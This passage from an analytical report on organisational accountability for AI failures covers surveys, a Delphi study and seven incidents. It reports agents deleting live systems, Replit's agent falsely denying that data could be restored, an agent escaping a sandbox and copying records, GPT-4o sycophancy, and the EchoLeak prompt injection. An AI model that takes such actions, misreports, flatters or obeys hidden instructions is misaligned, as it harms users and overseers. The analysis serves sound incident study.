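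HiddenLayer's announcement doesn't quote the question or define "conflict", which probably covers much milder things too. The 73% could include a company where two managers disagreed once about who should run a filter, as well as one that couldn't respond to an attack because nobody had the authority. The year before, HiddenLayer reported that 76% of organizations had "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. Chance could explain the difference between the two results, but "conflict" gives a gloomier impression than "debate".

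Some disagreement is healthy, and its absence may mean that the security and ML teams don't talk to each other. Teams can also disagree often when one person is clearly accountable, so the 73% figure doesn't contradict the IANS finding that most companies have one accountable executive.

HiddenLayer sells products that find a company's AI systems, scan models for threats, simulate attacks and monitor models in use. Companies are more likely to want these products if they believe AI security is in disarray. That doesn't make the figure false, but it is a reason to want the exact wording of the survey question. The sample size is also unclear, since the announcement gives 250 leaders and HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number may include people who took part in some other way.

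The survey suggests that many companies are still discussing who should run AI security controls. It doesn't show how often those discussions delay a repair or leave a system unprotected.

### The complaint about blame

Many CISOs fear taking the blame for AI risks they cannot control, a role TechTarget describes as familiar to them. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), companies adopted AI tools first and expected security teams to add policies and controls afterwards, which left those teams "responsible for decisions they didn't make".

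The *Global Security Research Report* from Fastly, where Erwin is CISO, covers 2,000 IT decision makers and found that 73% of organizations hold the CISO responsible for breaches. IANS found that CISOs own AI governance at 7% to 26% of companies. Together, the two findings offer some support for CISOs' complaint that their responsibility exceeds their authority.

But the two figures concern different things. Fastly's is about breaches in general, which have always been the CISO's job to prevent. A company can reasonably hold its CISO responsible for a stolen password and someone else responsible for its AI policy. Holding the CISO responsible is unfair in a narrower case, when the product team gives an agent access to customer records and unrestricted use of email, overrules the security team's objection, and then leaves the CISO to explain the leak to the board.

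Hale (2026), in *The fallout from AI is being felt further across the business*, reports that CIOs, like CISOs, are taking the blame for AI incidents. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found that the answer differs between studies and includes the chief technology officer, the vendor, the board and others. Some of this variation must come from the same differences in wording and respondents that affect the ownership surveys. The variation also suggests that a study of only one profession will tend to find that profession under threat.

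The security profession also has mixed feelings about taking responsibility for AI. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argued in April that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO", citing security leaders' technical depth and experience with risk. In August, IANS sympathized with security teams over decisions others had made. These positions are compatible, since a CISO can want more responsibility for AI and still object to getting it without authority. But according to IANS's October figures, few large companies have accepted the April argument.

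None of these figures measures what happened to anyone after an AI failure. Respondents who named the person who would take the blame were making a prediction, and companies may act differently after a real failure. To test the complaint, researchers could collect real incidents and record who had the power to prevent each one, who had warned about it, and who lost a bonus or a job. They would need to record each of these separately, because the person with authority may not be the person blamed.

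### A survey of experts about whole organizations

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should be responsible for AI risks, rather than who is. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

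The experts considered 24 kinds of risk and seven kinds of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialized AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users, and other people affected by AI. For each risk they knew about, they rated every actor's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm).

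The experts gave general-purpose AI developers and governance actors median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. "Governance actors" means governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the result doesn't support giving responsibility to a company's governance office. The experts gave people affected by AI only 2 or 3 for most risks, although they considered these people and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

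False information is one of the study's 24 risks, and the invented refund policy is a small example of it. If the company that trained the model claims that its customers are responsible for every wrong answer, the bank can point out that most experts would disagree, and ask for better tests or for notice before updates. The study wouldn't excuse the bank from its own duties, because the experts also gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

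The study does not establish which group within the bank is accountable, because the product, ML and security teams and the governance office all belong to a single deployer. Surveys of CISOs concern executives inside a company, while this study concerns companies, governments and the public, so their findings can both be right even when they identify completely different parties.

The ratings are also opinions about what ought to happen, from people who volunteered and may worry about AI more than most experts do. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America. Because people rated only the risks they knew about, the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the analysis. Saeri and colleagues counted answers about responsibility as a consensus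 only if more than 60% matched the median and at least 90% fell within one point of it. Ratings in the middle of the scale met this test less often than those at the extremes.

Saeri and colleagues argue that spreading responsibility among many actors may add layers of defense, or it may create an "accountability sink", in which so many actors share responsibility that nobody holds it. They recommend keeping primary responsibility with general-purpose AI developers and governance actors and treating everyone else's efforts as additional protection.

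The method might be more useful to a company than the results. MIT's *Responsibility* displays the ratings as a grid, with risks as rows and kinds of actor as columns. The bank could replace the columns with its own teams and ask people from each team to fill in the grid anonymously. It should ask separately about obligation, capability and causal influence, which the experts had to combine into one rating. People might agree that the ML team is best able to test refund answers and that the product team caused most of the risk, yet disagree about which team should take the lead.

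Seeing one another's reasons would clear up some misunderstandings among the bank's teams, such as a belief that the governance office already runs the tests. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data can't resolve. If the teams still disagreed after the third round, a senior executive would have to decide who is responsible.

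## Incident reports from AI products

Unlike surveys, reports on real AI failures can show who could have prevented the failure, who fixed it, and whether the company then reassigned responsibilities. Few reports cover all of this, because companies usually write them for customers or the press, but those on seven incidents from 2020 to 2026 are detailed enough to compare.

### Access mistakes around AI work

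In July 2020, researchers in Microsoft's AI division posted a download link for their image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub. They mistakenly set the link to give access to the whole storage account. This exposed 38 terabytes of private files, including backups of two employees' computers that held passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 and describes the discovery in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

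The link also let anyone change the files. The models were stored in a file format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in models that other researchers would download and trust. Microsoft reported that the leak exposed no customer data (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Preventing this leak required no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers could have kept the public files in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends. Security staff would have struggled to catch the mistake, because Microsoft's cloud keeps no record when someone creates this type of link. Their best chance to catch it came in October 2021, when the link expired. Someone extended it to 2051 the next day, and Wiz's timeline includes no security review at that point.

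Wiz reported the link to the Microsoft Security Response Center on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The mistake had lasted almost three years. Wiz concludes that security teams need to see more of what AI researchers do and should set rules for sharing training data. Wiz sells software for this kind of monitoring, but its conclusion fits both the facts and the isolation from security staff that data scientists described to Mink and colleagues.

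In a more recent case, an outside researcher's AI agent copied customer records from WorkOS, which sells infrastructure for software developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) summarizes the company's security bulletin about the incident. The researcher was testing the agent, which was designed to find security weaknesses, and said it escaped from its isolated test environment. It got into a WorkOS sales tool on October 25, 2026, and copied the records in bulk on October 30. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day, traced them to the tool and removed public access to it. The company disclosed the incident on November 2 and explained the agent's role four days later.

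The researcher could have prevented the incident with better containment, and WorkOS could have prevented it by keeping an internal tool off the public internet. WorkOS candidly listed four security gaps of its own. Its staff could not retrain or reconfigure the agent, so its security team had the same job as with a human intruder. The same was true for Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke in.

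### A prompt injection that took five months to fix

In January 2025, the startup Aim Security found that an attacker could steal a company's data by sending one email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and other Office programs. Copilot would read instructions hidden in the email while scanning the user's mail, search internal files and pass on what it found, without the user clicking on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

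Aim reported EchoLeak to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which also handled the leaked storage link. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had finished the fix by June 11, when Aim published its research. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, thought five months was a very long time. He said this was partly because it took time to get the right Microsoft teams involved and teach them about the flaw.

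Of the seven incidents, EchoLeak has the clearest evidence that uncertainty about who should act delayed a repair. That evidence is still only the word of one outsider, whose company sells protection against such attacks. EchoLeak was also harder to fix than the storage link. Microsoft could disable the link by replacing one key, but Copilot already had several defenses against attacks like EchoLeak, and Aim had got past all of them.

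Microsoft handled EchoLeak as a security flaw. In its advisory, according to SecurityWeek, the company called it "AI command injection", rated it critical, and told customers they didn't need to do anything because it had fixed the flaw on its own servers. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also classifies it as command injection, an established category for ordinary software.

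The repair is less final than that category suggests. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and Gruss thinks a lasting solution requires redesigning how agents work. In June 2026, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), the security company Varonis found another way to steal emails and authentication codes through Copilot, using specially written web links. Microsoft also patched this vulnerability.

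Security staff can keep closing individual routes like these, but patching a single flaw doesn't require anyone to make the product decision about whether one assistant should read strangers' emails and confidential files in the same task.

### Agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days trying to build software with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted data from the production database, which the live product uses. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin recovered the data manually.

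Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible." NDTV reported that Masad promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit began automatically separating the databases that customers experiment on from their live ones. It also improved its tools for restoring data and developed a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them.

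These changes limit the damage a bad decision can do. They help less with Lemkin's other complaint, that the agent invented data and reports to cover up bugs. SaaStr adds that the agent couldn't consult Replit's documentation about backups, which may partly explain its false answer about restoring the database. If so, the product team could reduce such errors by giving the agent the relevant pages, without retraining the model.

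A similar failure involved an Amazon agent in December 2025. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers the newspaper's claims and Amazon's replies.

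Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

Amazon accepts that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that the change did not need the usual approval from a second person. On either account, better access settings would therefore have prevented the outage. The dispute is mainly about whether the agent's choice also counts as a cause.

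Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the system, but an engineer repairing a cost-tracking service by hand might be much less likely to delete its whole environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but The Decoder's account of Amazon's replies includes no figures. The company could settle whether they are more common by comparing outages per thousand changes made with and without an agent, provided the changes were of similar difficulty.

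Both accounts have weaknesses. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon sells these tools to its cloud customers, as GeekWire points out. The accounts also differ on a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false," and a spokesperson later said the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. These changes apply to Amazon's own engineers. Kiro asks permission before acting by default, but customers still have to decide which actions it may take. Replit, by contrast, built its new limit into the product.

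### An edited explanation

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, someone deleted those words before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the two versions and Amazon's response.

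According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked the distinction between an AI tool that writes bad code and one that gives bad advice.

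The wiki's editors could have prevented that incident by keeping the wiki up to date, the AI tool's builders by making the tool check how old a page was, and the engineer by verifying the advice. Whoever ran the affected systems could have contained the damage. If the meeting's document doesn't mention AI, the tool's builders are less likely to leave the meeting with something to fix. However, the edit could have been a fair correction if only one incident really involved AI.

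According to Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the systems behind Amazon's online stores, planned to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, but Amazon denies introducing any such requirement. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon temporarily tightened its rules, though Amazon says this was not aimed at AI-written code.

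### A wrong answer about a refund

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's online policy, which did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt applied after flying and did not get a refund.

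In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

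Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. He also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, but the reasoning is simple enough that other companies would be unwise to count on a different result.

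Under the decision, a company can't pass responsibility to its software. Rivers didn't decide which part of the company should have caught the error, because he didn't need to know who wrote, tested or maintained the chatbot. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Either way, someone could have found the contradiction by comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to.

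A payment of 812 dollars gives a company little reason to do that. A few days of testing by an engineer would probably cost more, so testing makes financial sense only if the company expects many similar claims or bad publicity. Moffatt also persisted for over a year, and customers who gave up after the first refusal cost the airline nothing.

### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's launch review

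On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how it got through the company's tests.

During this stage of training, the model writes responses, software scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses that score well. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been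 keeping sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are:

honest answer: 0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.9 − 0.4w

flattering answer: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.7 + 0.2w

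The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. Suppose one team makes a change that raises w from 0 to 0.2. The honest answer still scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.74. A second team's change, tested separately, also raises w by 0.2 and looks safe. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.74. Neither team's own test could have revealed this fault, so someone has to test for it with both changes in place.

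OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's behavior generally looked good. The small group of users who received the model in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the existing one, also seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model thought that it "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems.

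OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, because the numbers were favorable and the signals from users were positive. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, since a company that stopped for every vague worry would rarely release anything.

The A/B tests mostly measured whether people liked the model, though, and people often like flattery. Testing it on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. A small trial can also miss rare harm. According to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous each week, a week-long trial with 10,000 users would probably have included no such case, but a release to everyone would have affected about 5,000 people in the same week.

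OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Its review was therefore weaker on problems that need no attacker, such as sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored use of the update for two days and by Sunday, April 27, concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

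OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with false statements, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. The company also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an optional early trial for users, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

Willison (2025), a software developer, had criticized OpenAI's first statement as thin. He compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. The longer statement is unusually open about the testers' doubts, but OpenAI writes "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who overruled the testers or who can now stop a launch. Delaying a popular update because a tester felt uneasy would be better evidence that OpenAI had changed than its promise.

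### The cases compared

| Incident | Attacker | What failed | Who acted | How the company described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link, 2020–2023 | None known | Permissions on shared files | Microsoft, after a report to its security response center | Accidental data exposure |
| Air Canada chatbot, 2022 | None | Chatbot's answer, which contradicted the website | Customer service, then the tribunal | "Misleading words" for which it denied liability |
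| EchoLeak, 2025 | Only the researchers who found it | Copilot's defenses against hidden instructions | Microsoft's security response center and product teams | Critical security flaw |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | None | Training signals and launch review | OpenAI, team not named | Failure to catch a behavior problem |
| Replit database, 2025 | None | Agent's access to live data, and its false statements | Chief executive and engineers | Something that "should never be possible" |
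| AWS outage, 2025 | None | Permissions, missing approval and, according to the Financial Times, the agent's choice | AWS, team not named | User error |
| WorkOS records, 2026 | An outside researcher's agent, apparently by accident | Researcher's containment and WorkOS's internal tool | WorkOS, team not named | Security incident without malicious intent |

Tighter access controls would have prevented or limited five of the seven failures, whether or not there was an attacker. The exceptions are Air Canada and GPT-4o, where the harm came from what the model told people. Security staff can therefore prevent much of the damage that isn't caused by attacks, but somebody else has to check ordinary answers.

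### How labels assign the repair

Companies usually have a separate process for each type of failure, so the description of an incident affects who works on it. A report of a security flaw goes to a team whose job is to receive it. Microsoft's Security Response Center had to find the right people to fix EchoLeak, a flaw that was new to them, and the company later published an advisory.

Moffatt also reported a fault, with a screenshot, but sent it to customer service, which was mainly concerned with whether to pay a refund. An employee made a note about the chatbot, but the tribunal didn't establish whether anyone acted on it. The imaginary bank could have the same gap if its security team accepts reports of stolen records but nobody accepts reports of invented policies.

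When a company calls a failure a model error, the ML team usually gets the work of measuring how often the error occurs and training the model to reduce it. The team can do this for years without anyone having to decide whether the error rate is acceptable. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of recognized safety risks. Once it made behavior a reason to block launches, someone had to decide before each release whether the error rate was acceptable.

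Calling an incident user error puts the burden on the person operating the tool or on their manager. The usual remedies are training, narrower permissions and a second approval, and the tool's builders may not have to change anything. Masad treated the deletion of Lemkin's data as a fault in the product, which Replit's engineers had to fix for every customer, although Replit could have blamed Lemkin for giving an agent access to a live database. Amazon called a similar deletion user error, and the safeguards it named were for its own staff. The companies may have responded differently partly because Lemkin was a customer complaining in public, while the AWS engineers were employees.

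None of this proves that the label causes the difference. A company could decide who will do the repair and then pick a description to match, or its lawyers could choose the wording with a lawsuit in mind. Amazon denied that AI was at fault and still changed how its engineers work. The best evidence that the label matters is OpenAI's change of rules, because the testers' concern was the same before and after, and only whether it could block a launch changed.

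A company often has to act before it knows which label is right. On October 30, WorkOS could not have known whether a criminal or a stray research agent was copying its records. It removed public access before it learned where the agent came from.

The final report could also list several causes, each with its own owner. For the December outage at AWS, these would include the engineer's excessive permissions, the missing second approval and the reported choice by the agent, Kiro, to delete everything. Amazon named safeguards for permissions and approvals, but none that would make Kiro less likely to make that choice.

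### What the reports leave out

Companies write most of these accounts, and they have customers, investors and possible lawsuits to consider. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never published it. The public therefore has a short rebuttal from the company and a newspaper story based on anonymous sources, and can't check either against the report. Outside accounts have biases too, since Wiz and Aim sell security products and Lemkin was an angry customer. The Air Canada decision is the most independent source, but the tribunal considered only the evidence needed to settle a small claim.

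Public databases have the same problems. The OECD's AI incident monitor uses AI to write its summaries. It lists the storage leak as an AI incident in OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023), although researchers sharing weather data could have made the same mistake. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the December outage to a malfunction of Kiro, despite Amazon's denial. A count of AI incidents thus depends partly on which description of each event the database uses.

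In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, collected 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. The cases suggest that such failures are not isolated, but they can't show how often the failures happen, because nobody knows how many agents companies run or how many failures they don't disclose.

Disclosure is also selective because a fault that product and security teams catch together before launch will probably not be reported publicly. Outsiders (Wiz, Aim, Moffatt, Lemkin and the Financial Times) exposed most of the seven failures. Incident reports therefore include very few cases in which the division of responsibility worked, so they can't be used to tell which arrangement fails least often.

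Disagreements inside a company are the hardest part of an incident for outsiders to see. OpenAI chose to mention its testers' unease, and Amazon's edited document became public only because the Financial Times saw both versions. The accounts of the other failures mention no employee who objected beforehand. Perhaps nobody objected, or someone warned a manager and the company left that out.

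## Shared vocabulary and tools

Severity scores and incident forms exist because people with different jobs needed something they could all use, even if they used it differently. These shared documents also reflect earlier arguments between a company's teams over failures, which outsiders rarely learn about.

Star and Griesemer (1989) called such things boundary objects in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*. They studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment limits where species live. He relied on amateur collectors, who enjoyed camping trips and wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and on trappers and farmers, who wanted payment. Collectors and biologists used maps with the same outline of the state, but the collectors' maps showed campsites and trails, while the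 biologists' maps showed ecological zones.

Grinnell also gave collectors a standard form to fill in for each animal they caught. They could complete it without understanding his theories, but he had to keep the instructions simple enough that they would. Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without agreeing, and describe each of the museum's protocols as "a record of the process of reconciliation". By the same reasoning, a field on an AI incident form is evidence that one team once needed a fact from another, and a missing field may mean that nobody with enough influence asked for it.

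*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* applies the idea to AI governance, where engineers build a system, lawyers assess it and managers run it, and each group understands it differently.

Shared terms can also mislead. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, describe "counterfeit boundary objects", which each side wrongly believes the other reads the same way. Suppose the imaginary bank's governance officer asks whether the agent has passed red teaming, and the security team says yes because it tried to break in and failed. The officer may conclude that someone has checked the agent's answers about refunds. Lasser-Chere and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often such misunderstandings happen, but several of the most common words in AI assurance could easily cause them.

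### "Safety" and "security"

People usually distinguish safety from security by asking whether there is an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message that is altered on its way to the receiver. To guard against noise on the line, the sender can include a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver computes the number again, and if the message has changed, the two don't match. An attacker who makes the same change can also compute a new checksum, so to guard against attackers the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

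By this rule, the bank's stolen records are a security failure and the invented refund policy is a safety failure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which uses the chipmaker NVIDIA's definitions, also classifies false answers under safety and data theft under security.

The rule works less well for deciding who should prevent a failure. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50. A dishonest customer could trick an agent into issuing a larger refund without approval, or the agent could do so by mistake. One check in the refund software prevents both, so two teams have little reason to argue over whether the approval requirement is a security or a safety requirement.

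Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of agents. In 85% of them, the designers stated no verifiable requirements. Most of these designers gave no requirements at all, and the rest gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe," a term they did not define. Some of the dispute over vocabulary may persist because nobody has written down what the agent must not do.

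Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, instead defines a system as safe when the risk from the whole system, including the people who use it, is low enough for society to tolerate. Security, in this account, means enforcing a policy that the system's owner wrote, often around a single component, and the work never ends because attackers adapt. Singhal concludes that the safety frameworks of frontier labs are closer to security, because the developers set the limits and judge whether their own models stay within them.

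Under this definition, the bank's ban on sending out records would be a security matter even when the agent breaks it by accident. Whether customers can rely on what the agent tells them would be a safety matter, and meeting the bank's own pass mark wouldn't be enough to show that they can. That is a useful warning for a governance office that sets the pass mark itself. But the definition is less useful in the first hour after a leak, when the bank's staff need to know whether somebody is about to try again.

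*Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) argues that the distinction between safety and security "collapses" for agents. An attacker can make a well-behaved agent cause harm by planting false entries in its memory, and an agent that is well defended against outsiders can still pursue a harmful goal. These examples show that a company needs both kinds of protection, but not that the two are the same, because attackers, unlike accidents, change tactics when they fail.

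### "Red teaming"

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Security specialists later adopted the term for simulated intrusions in which testers behave like real attackers. In generative AI, it increasingly means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

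Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China and found both meanings in use. Two interviewees from outside testing firms described simulating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. Others described looking for harmful content before the public could see it, and one compared the job to content moderation.

The two groups also publish separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers described scanning or breaking into the ordinary software around the model. Company teams may be less divided than the literature, since *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a Microsoft team that covers both safety and security by emulating attacks on whole systems.

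Sinha and colleagues want security and machine learning teams to merge, because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whether or not it goes through the model. Others prefer separate programs for AI, and fear that bringing in cybersecurity's habits would give a young field the wrong structure. The case for merging is strong in the example of the bank's stolen records, because the attack starts with a sentence and ends with an email leaving the network, and a team that understood only one end could miss it.

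Even a merged team might not find the invented refund policy, because someone playing an attacker has little reason to ask an ordinary question about a fee. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A governance officer would learn more by asking what the testers tried, which parts of the system they could touch, and whether anyone tested normal use.

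Majumdar and colleagues prefer an older, broader meaning of "red team", a group that questions the whole plan from the start. At the bank, such a team would ask whether a support agent needs to send free-form email at all. This is more a product question than a security question, and a team that joins a week before launch is too late to raise it.

### "Vulnerability"

Security analysts use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw that one person can report and another can patch, but a tendency in a model may have no patch. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, notes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

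Suppose hidden text in an email fools the bank's agent once in 20 attempts, and retraining reduces that to once in 200. An attacker who sends 200 such emails still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The ML team could reasonably call the tenfold reduction a large improvement while the security team still considers the problem open.

AI companies' published policies for reporting flaws show which problems they consider in scope. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 vendors. More than a third had no channel for such reports, and only 48 explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its own rules) in 27%, and false answers in 17%. These percentages can't refer to all 264 vendors, since so few mention AI flaws, and probably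 cover only those that took a position.

If someone reported to the model's supplier that the bank's agent was inventing refunds, the supplier would therefore often reply that the program doesn't cover it. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents. Most of these concerned harmful or false content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical flaws.

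An opposing view is that the mechanism matters less than the result. A command that leaks private data has exposed a vulnerability, whether it went to a database or a language model. This view covers the stolen records but not the refund policy, which leaks no data.

Sinha and colleagues compare unpatchable AI flaws to Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that the industry manages by patching particular attacks and making others harder to carry out. They suggest treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class and each working attack as a separate case within it. Microsoft's two Copilot leaks would then be two closed cases in a class that remains open. This seems the most practical compromise, provided that someone is responsible for the class as well as the cases.

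### AI agents as insiders

According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, Microsoft's chief executive argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports that 78% of the 600 CISOs surveyed by the security company Trellix already included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk.

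Comparing an AI system to an insider is useful because security staff already know how to handle people with legitimate access. They limit what each account can do, log its use, and cancel its credentials when something looks wrong. Insider risk covers careless employees as well as thieves, so staff can respond to a leak without first deciding whether it was an attack or an accident.

In the Trellix survey, 95% of companies had linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. Pogorelec points out that this figure counts any linked incident, however minor. People still caused most insider incidents. On average, careless staff accounted for 43%, deliberate abuse for 29%, and AI systems for 28%.

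But an agent differs from an employee in ways the word "insider" doesn't convey. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that background checks and discipline transfer poorly to agents because they assume a person who persists and develops through experience. A reprimand won't make the bank's agent more careful next week. Like a machine's reliability record, the agent's record helps predict how it will perform in conditions like those it has already met, but it isn't evidence of character. The supplier may also replace the model while the agent's account keeps the same name. And because every copy of the agent has the same weaknesses, they can all make the same mistake at once, which a bank's employees are unlikely to do.

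The word may also shift responsibility toward the CISO, whose department usually handles insider risk. In the Trellix survey, 92% of CISOs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, yet 52% of companies had not implemented an insider-risk strategy.

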